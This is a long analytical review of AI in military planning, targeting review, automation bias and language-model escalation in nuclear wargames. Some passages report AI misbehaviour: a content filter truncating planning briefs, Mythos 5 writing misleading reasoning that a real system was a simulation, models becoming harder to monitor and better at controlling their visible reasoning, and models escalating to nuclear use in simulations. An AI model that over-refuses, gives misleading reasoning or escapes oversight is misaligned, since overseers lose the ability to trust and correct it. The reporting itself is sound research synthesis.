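Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time, and errors were random and went uncaught, all 13 steps would be right only about 67% of the time. MASH was a first attempt at linking steps by feeding one tool's output into the next. Afterwards, Ohlund reported faster decisions but said analysis of the data was still under way (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

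The Air Force published no validity figures for its July 2026 experiment either. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Ohlund said the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems are more like war, but a score such as 97% means much less when experts can disagree about which plans are valid.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent language models on mission analysis, the early step in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Because mission analysis has no single right answer, the experts also listed what a good staff would notice, as 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and an AI model marked the briefs against them.

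The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs included 58% of the required points that appeared in a single document, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that a planner had to infer. Most failures were omissions. In one brief on a crisis over Cuba, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of its killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. A commander who read the brief would find nothing wrong in it. Each brief also contained three to five mistakes that the experts had warned against, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

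Giving the models more time to reason made little difference. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter also cut off nine briefs mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the crises. A staff that relied on this model would have needed another way to plan for that crisis.

Nobody knows whether a human staff would score higher or lower than 62%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human briefs to compare with the models', because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Four trained planners who marked a sample of the models' work split two against two on 26 of 190 judgements about whether a brief had made a given point.

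Staff and software can also miss the same thing. In a US Army War College exercise, students had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from Donovan, a planning assistant that ran GPT-4o. Neither the students nor Donovan raised Taiwan. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the facilitator had noticed students leaving Taiwan out ever since it faded from the news. An assistant helps a staff most when it catches what the staff overlooks, but nothing in the scenario or the students' papers prompted Donovan to bring up Taiwan. The students' final policy was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, however, so they did not simply copy the software.

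GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some of Donovan's other faults were specific to systems of that time. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in a May 2025 wargame, Donovan estimated movement times from patterns in text instead of calculating them and could not reason reliably about geography. A model that can run a calculator or a mapping program does not have to rely on patterns in text. But Donovan's funding did not cover further development, so its performance did not improve even after testers found the faults.

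Complaints about geography have continued. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), Colonel Ryan Bell said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are not good at developing courses of action. Bell commands the brigade whose staff used software to draft its orders. The two accounts are consistent, because software can draft an order from a transcript without knowing the terrain if planners have already worked out where to go. The DASH-3 tools did handle routes and fuel, but developers had built them for that job.

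The Air Force now plans to use the same kinds of tool to develop courses of action for both sides in its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who runs the service's studies and analysis division, said in November 2026 that it does not really know how to include the fog of war. Niewood thinks AI models of individual commanders might help. Using the same tools on both sides risks hiding a plan's weaknesses. If a tool never generates the option of moving missile launchers into a tunnel, the simulated enemy will not try it, and a plan with no answer to that move will do well in the game.

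### Whether the staff understand the plan

Another War College game, on 18 July 2025, shows why a staff's understanding matters separately from the quality of its plan. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players realised this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

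Donovan's mistake was a failure of validity, and a better model might not have made it. The player's reply suggests a different problem, which is that the player still relied on Donovan's approval after the team had found the flaw. Better software might make such reliance more common, since players would find fewer flaws. Still, this was one remark in one game, and people also stick with bad first plans from senior officers. Laboratory experiments give better evidence of how common automation bias is.

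Military staffs learn by making plans. Wilcox and Pfaff quote General Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Suppose a staff debates whether to cross a river by the bridge or the ford, and chooses the bridge. If the enemy then destroys the bridge, the staff already know how deep the ford is and which vehicles can use it. A staff that received a finished plan from software would still have to find out. But the software could also free the staff to study both crossings more closely, so its effect depends on how the commander uses the time saved.

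*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used AI agents for mission analysis. Even if the pair wrote an equally good brief, only two people would have worked through the problem, and a real headquarters also needs supply, artillery and intelligence officers who understand it. The college could measure the difference in understanding by changing the situation after the briefing, switching off the software and timing how long each team took to adjust.

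There is little evidence on whether AI improves military planning or only speeds it up. Scale AI, which makes the AI tool Donovan and wants the Pentagon to use AI in many more wargames, concedes that pilot projects have produced too little comparative evidence to guide doctrine or purchasing.

The staff college's other reports are more favourable. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI sped up planning in a November 2025 wargame and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. The students and faculty had received two hours of basic instruction, including how to override the AI's outputs, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. Applying doctrine correctly is useful for beginners, but they may still not know why a particular plan should work.

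In another of the college's wargames, software did help a staff understand their own plan. An instructor and two students describe in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* how they used a language model to judge the result of each turn. In one turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the battalion at 75% of its strength and the enemy at 40%, which the staff thought too optimistic.

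When the planners asked for the model's reasoning, its output cited full aircraft and artillery support. They realised that they had assumed, without saying so, that this support would achieve little. They ran the turn again with weak support from both, and the battalion finished at 55%.

The instructor and students conclude that the model's logic was sound, but the reruns show only that its answer moved in the right direction when they changed the inputs. A real battalion might do much better or worse than 75%. Rerunning a turn is still a good way to examine an opaque system, because it doesn't rely on the model's explanation being true. It also made the staff's assumption explicit, so they could argue about it.

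The same trial shows how easily a staff can bias the result. When the planners gave the model a detailed list of everything their own side was doing, it consistently favoured that side. When they gave it only the main effort and key tasks, they found the results more realistic. However, they were judging realism partly by instinct, and their instinct about the air support had just proved wrong.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) studied a small group of students who had access to a language model during four planning exercises at the Marine Corps's staff college in 2024–25. According to surveys and the vendor's records, the students used it mostly in mission analysis. They also used it more when working outside their own specialism. One Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when playing a logistics or information planner than when planning artillery.

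It makes sense for officers to use AI to learn the basics of an unfamiliar subject quickly, but they then rely on it most where they are least able to spot its mistakes. An artillery officer who reads a logistics summary, for example, may not know that it should have mentioned fuel. The best model in MA-Bench also met only 62% of the requirements for mission analysis.

Later in planning, students used the model less, though those who kept using it reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suspect that these students were a self-selected group who had become better at using it. Other students asked the person next to them instead. Chapa and Cantu see this partly as a barrier to adoption, and recommend fixed points in the process at which teams must consult AI. However, conversation helps a staff reach a shared understanding of its plan, so these checkpoints would do more good if teams also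 had to discuss the output.

*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) gives the most detailed account of AI in real planning. Christopher Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, where staff used language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System, to design a campaign. The models were very good at turning guidance into orderly drafts, and Denzel thinks this is also the danger. A draft may give equal weight to strengthening the alliance, preparing for war and supporting diplomacy, with tasks listed under each. It looks finished, but nobody has decided which aims take priority if there are not enough people or ships for all of them.

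Denzel acknowledges that staffs were writing balanced plans that avoided hard choices long before AI. But writing a coherent plan used to take so much work that planners were likely to run into those choices along the way. With AI, they can produce a coherent plan before they have thought about them. Denzel describes staffs who agreed that software cannot replace judgement, but then treated its recommendations as if the commander had already decided.

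Denzel's team made better use of the models' speed by generating several descriptions of the headquarters' purpose and looking for where each one failed. Each description made sense of some of the command's work by playing down another part. After seeing this repeatedly, the planners advised the commander to stop looking for a single purpose and accept three roles with separate missions.

This is one participant's account, and a good staff might have reached the same conclusion without AI. Still, the method is easy to copy. Denzel wants planners to give commanders several AI-generated versions of a plan, with an analysis of where each one fails, so that the choices are visible. The models can write the versions in minutes, but finding the failures and deciding what to do about them takes time, so a staff that uses AI this way may not finish any sooner.

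## Can people judge recommendations they cannot see the reasons for?

The War College player who defended a flawed plan because the software had approved it could see the flaw, but an officer reviewing a recommended target often cannot see what is wrong with it. Armed forces count on this review to catch the software's mistakes, yet the officer may have a minute to decide, no reasons to examine and little chance of learning afterwards whether the decision was right. Reviewers may accept bad advice (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion).

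### Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence crews faced this problem long before modern AI. The US Army's Patriot batteries and the US Navy's Aegis warships both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and can identify a threat and fire at it without human input unless someone stops them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the Army and Navy taught their crews to treat these very similar systems differently.

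The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic firing the default for Patriot, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews a reason to trust it, and critics later faulted their training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, both of which the system had misclassified.

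Human approval did not prevent these mistakes. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified radar track. Breaking Defense reports that a crew shot down the F-18 after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

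The Navy favoured human judgement. Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, even when the Aegis combat system is in an automatic mode, and the Navy's training material warns them that parts of the system may fail. But in 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after reporting it as a military aircraft descending, although Aegis had correctly identified it as civilian and its data showed it climbing. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, a year earlier.

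Two services and a handful of accidents are too few to show how much of the difference came from training. The circumstances also differed, since Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, while the *Vincennes* was already in a battle. The *Vincennes* case suggests that better information might not solve the problem, because the crew had the aircraft's altitude in front of them and misread it. Crews can also distrust a machine and still be quick to fire. A 1991 Navy manual warned that the equipment that asks aircraft to identify themselves might be faulty, but it told sailors to assume that an aircraft was hostile if it gave no correct reply and time was short.

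### Experiments with known answers

People who study accidents can learn only about the mistakes that somebody noticed. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave people seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. An adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

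Horowitz and Kahn had first given this test to about 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. People with a middling background in AI relied most on the AI's advice. They had a 25% chance of changing their answer because of it, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore be riskier than none, though these figures include people who changed from a wrong answer to a right one.

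In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

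The cadets also responded sensibly to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right. The public got 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have less reason to resist advice.

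Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, which the researchers interpret as algorithm aversion. This probably overstates the problem, because the cadet total seems to include trials in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The researchers count 516 cadet trials, close to the total of about 524 expected if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them.

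*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance on AI in a task where people could not check their answers. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

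| | University participants (135) | Online participants (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Online participants still changed their identifications in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box, so a human appearance was not necessary to persuade them. Participants had no evidence that the robot was competent, and nobody told them whether any of their earlier answers had been right. They were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers, so deferring to a partner would have been reasonable if that partner was competent.

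The rates in the two experiments are not directly comparable, but the difference between the tasks probably matters. An officer who receives a detector's label along with the image is much like the cadets, who could look at the aircraft again. An officer who receives a score that software calculated from thousands of intercepted calls is closer to Holbrook's participants. Reviewers who can check less base their decisions more on how competent the machine seems.

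### Studies of soldiers and officers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. A co-author's article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), which appears to describe the same work, reports that people approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from the software.

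This is valuable evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But people can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it more than it deserves. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to compare how often people approve correct and incorrect recommendations. Participants in an experiment also don't have a commander pressing them for more targets quickly. The co-author calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

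In experiments published by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI advice made no detectable difference to decisions, good or bad. The researchers suggest that participants were confident enough in what they could perceive directly to do without it. They warn against assuming the same would happen in battle.

Senior officers also express cautious views when asked directly. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. These preferences are sensible, but an officer who holds them can still miss an error when busy.

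Advice can also change what people think is worth doing. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a fictional war. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The share was almost the same with the robot (49%) as with the human (48%).

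The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the cost of more soldiers, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. Sixteen returned to their original answer. No group answered the questions without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. The study is also small. Still, about half the cadets changed their answers after a written recommendation, on the kind of decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for people because no forecast can settle it.

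It is unclear how well these results apply to a working headquarters. Staff officers have training and experience that students and online volunteers lack, which should make them harder to mislead. But they also get tired, answer to superiors, and may have watched the same software perform well for months, which could make them easier to mislead. According to research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines of varying accuracy. Each West Point cadet judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and Holbrook's participants judged 12 targets, so neither experiment measured how well someone reviews the 300th target of a shift.

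Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble military targeting, so their percentages are a poor estimate of how often officers would defer to a machine. The experiment is still good evidence that people can defer heavily to a machine they cannot check. The West Point results apply more directly to new lieutenants than to the colonels and lawyers who approve strikes.

### How many wrong targets survive review

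The number of errors that get past reviewers depends on the number of proposed targets as well as on the reviewers' skill. Suppose software proposes *N* targets, a share *e* of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets left is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. The reviewers remove 30 of the 50 wrong targets, and 20 remain. If the software then proposes 5,000 targets at the same error rate, 250 are wrong. If the reviewers, now in a hurry, catch only 20% of them, 200 remain. The number of proposals has grown fivefold, but the number of wrong targets on the headquarters' approved list has grown tenfold.

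These catch rates are invented, but the rate would fall because reviewers would have less time for each target. Ten reviewers who work eight hours each have 4,800 minutes in total, which allows nearly five minutes for each of 1,000 targets but less than one minute for each of 5,000. To keep the number of missed errors at 20, they would have to catch 92% of errors with a fifth of the time per target.

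Better software may help more than better review. If engineers cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, only 50 of the 5,000 proposals are wrong. Even if reviewers then trust the software so much that they catch only 10% of the errors, 45 wrong targets remain instead of 200. But if the software is brittle and its error rate jumps to 20% in unfamiliar conditions, the same trusting reviewers would leave 900 wrong targets on the list.

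A reviewer can also catch many errors without judging well. Suppose a reviewer of the original 1,000 targets distrusts the software and rejects 60% of its proposals at random. On average, that removes 30 of the 50 wrong targets, but also 570 of the 950 right ones. Of the 400 targets left, 5% are wrong, as before. A second reviewer who finds the same 30 errors without rejecting any right targets leaves a list of 970, of which about 2% are wrong. Both reviewers prevent the same number of mistaken strikes, but only the second can tell right targets from wrong ones. Algorithm aversion among Israeli personnel is therefore only partly reassuring.

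The formula also counts only the targets the software proposed, so it leaves out what Johnson warned officers may never see, such as a more important target or a report that families had moved into a building. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this a "triage trap", in which software narrows the commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. The West Point experiment could not measure such omissions, because cadets could respond only to advice they had received.

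### When the reviewer uses the same record

Like a cross-check between AI systems, human review is most useful when it draws on evidence the first system did not use. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong targets are clinics that an old database still lists as barracks, and the other ten are objects that the software misidentified in photographs. The reviewers have the same database and photographs. They catch eight of the ten misidentified objects but none of the clinics, because they rely on the same outdated listings. They therefore catch 16% of the wrong targets and miss the other 42.

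A second team of equal skill would catch about 80% of the two remaining misread objects but none of the clinics, leaving about 40 wrong targets. If the teams had instead worked from independent evidence and each caught 60% of all errors, only eight would remain. An hour of new drone video that exposed half of the clinics would therefore prevent far more errors than another review of the same evidence.

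Official procedure can hide this problem. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may each do their job properly when approving a target file, yet all rely on the same database entry. The lawyer can correctly conclude that striking a barracks would be lawful without checking that the building is a barracks. The three approvals then look like three checks on the building's identity, though nobody has checked it since the entry was made.

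Reviewers may also learn the software's mistakes. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with help from a biased AI and then worked without it. They kept making the same kind of error and also applied the learned bias to ambiguous images. If analysts do the same, a headquarters that removes the software for a day to test its staff may not get an independent view. Keeping some analysts who have not used the system would work better, though a busy staff may struggle to spare them.

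### Do explanations help?

One remedy is to design the software to show the reasons for its recommendations. This would help most if explanations made reviewers more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice. An explanation that simply makes advice more convincing may help reviewers accept good advice, but it could also lead them to accept more bad advice.

In the Israeli research, participants were less willing to act on information from the software than from human officers, but giving them more detailed information eliminated this gap. The summary of *Black Box Warfare* also reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. These results are encouraging if the software was right and participants had been too suspicious of it, but greater willingness to strike would be a worse outcome if the software was wrong.

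In medical research, clinicians' diagnoses were 9.1 percentage points less accurate when a biased AI gave them advice with explanations than when they worked without AI. Their expertise alone did not enable them to use the explanations to find the AI's errors. Research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin similarly suggests that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The best designs prompt users to question the output and verify it themselves.

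Making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only when they ask for it, may reduce overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures did so. But participants in their own experiments had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Making reviewers decide first is probably not enough if they have nothing to check the machine's answer against.

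The content of the explanation matters too. Suppose software marks a building as a command post, with the explanation that the building is large, has several aerials and appears in the database as a military site. The reviewer has three more reasons to approve the strike, but no way to tell whether the database is right. If the explanation instead shows that the database entry is eight years old and that nobody has photographed the entrance since, the reviewer knows to ask for a recent photograph. An opaque system can provide this information, because listing the sources and their dates does not require understanding how the network combined them.

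Many language models seem easier to judge because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this reasoning can expose mistakes, but it may be incomplete or misleading, as in the cybersecurity incident where Mythos 5 kept writing that a real system was a simulation. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models.

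For a headquarters, this means that a more capable planning model could be harder to supervise. A staff might ask why it recommends crossing a river at the ford and get an explanation that cites the current, the enemy's artillery and the state of the bridge. The model may have based its recommendation on something the explanation leaves out. The staff can and should still check each stated fact, but confirming them all would not prove that they were the reasons for the recommendation.

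Interpretability researchers try to get around this by studying a model's internal activity directly, with mixed results. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that the company's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Work on translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

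Even a good translation would give a reviewer more text to assess. The staff college's method of changing the inputs and rerunning the model could show, for example, whether a recommendation to strike depends on one old database entry. But each rerun takes time to set up and interpret, and a reviewer with less than a minute per target could not do this for every target.

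## Do language models make crises in wargames more dangerous?

A staff that cannot find out why a model recommends something can still study what the model tends to recommend. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there are no real cases to test a model on. Researchers instead use wargames, in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and see the consequences.

### Human players with imagined machines

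RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a game in which people played the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future conflict. Players could choose how freely their forces' autonomous systems acted, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation.

RAND's researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Suppose a navy halts its ships just outside a disputed zone to show restraint. An admiral on the other side may see an offer to talk, while software that tracks distances and weapons may register only that the ships are within range.

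This was a single game, and its machines behaved as the people involved thought such machines would. It illustrates the concern that competition for speed causes escalation, but it could not reveal tendencies that nobody had imagined.

### Early language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play every side of a wargame. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which newer ones have since replaced.

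All five language models tested showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. But no humans played, so the results cannot show whether people would have escalated less.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human players. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between American warships and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. After learning that the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, they chose a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, usually by writing out a discussion between imaginary team members.

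GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets, but they were not simply more aggressive, because all three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon.

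The models' imaginary advisers disagreed too little, and describing all of them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the decisions. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. The top priority, protecting American lives, may have outweighed the rest.

### Different answers to the same question

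Answers chosen from a list of actions are easy to count, but a commander would usually ask for advice in words. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) adapted the Taiwan game and asked five models for written recommendations. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair, then repeated this 20 times.

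Their measure gives 0 to identical texts and about 1 to unrelated ones. In trials on other texts, swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance. All five models gave answers that differed this much, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness, but the answers still changed when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the answers more than chance had. A staff officer who gets the same answer twice from one prompt may therefore get a different answer if a colleague words the question differently.

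Two different recommendations can both be sensible, and two human staffs would probably disagree too. The inconsistency matters most if officers see only one answer and assume the model would always give it.

A model's choices can also change during a long game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked some civilian targets, with Llama choosing an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average score for civilian casualties that the models' strikes would cause rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Human commanders may also accept more harm as a war gets worse, but the simulations had no human players for comparison.

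### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. At the nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew the change was accidental.

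In all 21 games, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, which begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". Both sides did so in 95% of games. At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in 20 games (95%), and the level of threatening to destroy cities in 16 (76%).

The table gives the share of the 14 times each model played a side in which it reached each level or a higher one.

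| Model | Nuclear signalling | Limited nuclear strike | Threat to cities | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne describes the 95% figure as tactical nuclear use, but it probably overstates how often the models decided to use nuclear weapons. Two of the options above a limited strike are threats, so a model could pass that level without firing anything. Three times, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The totals also include levels that a model reached by accident. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action.

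No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times, or in about 7% of decisions.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its games. With one, it won six of eight games and reached that level in every game. An officer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

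GPT-5.2's opponents misread its restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. RAND had worried about machines misreading people, but these models also misread each other, even though each could see a record of its opponent's recent announcements and actions.

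The rules rewarded this behavior. After each turn, the side that had taken the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession would usually have lost territory. A threat against cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which made a small nuclear strike more rewarding. The models received the changes in territory but not the formula behind them.

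The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the destruction of the country's political system. Payne acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the accompanying story.

### What caused the escalation?

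In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They see a wargame's main product as a record of human judgement under pressure, and consider the discussion afterwards, when players explain their choices, essential. They would rather use models to write scenarios, help players think through an enemy's options and analyse the notes.

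Payne's results are weak evidence about whether an American president would use nuclear weapons. But a president's advisers may use these models, in which case the models' tendencies are worth studying even if they don't predict what a president would do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to influence those decisions through advice than to make them.

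Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept a limited defeat. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn the threats without the doubts. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 presumably learned from much the same books as the other models and was far more restrained in the games without deadlines.

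The rules of the game may matter more. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran a few games between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

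League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran too few games to settle the matter. They propose testing one version of one model in a single scenario, varying whether it chooses moves from a list or writes its own, and whether it sets its own goal or receives one. This would take a few hundred runs. If most of the escalation disappeared when the model set its own goal, that would be only partly reassuring, because commanders normally give their staff a goal.

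### How often models choose nuclear options

Payne ran only 21 games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, many more questions, though simpler ones. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences about threats to that country's survival. They put every version to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

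In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

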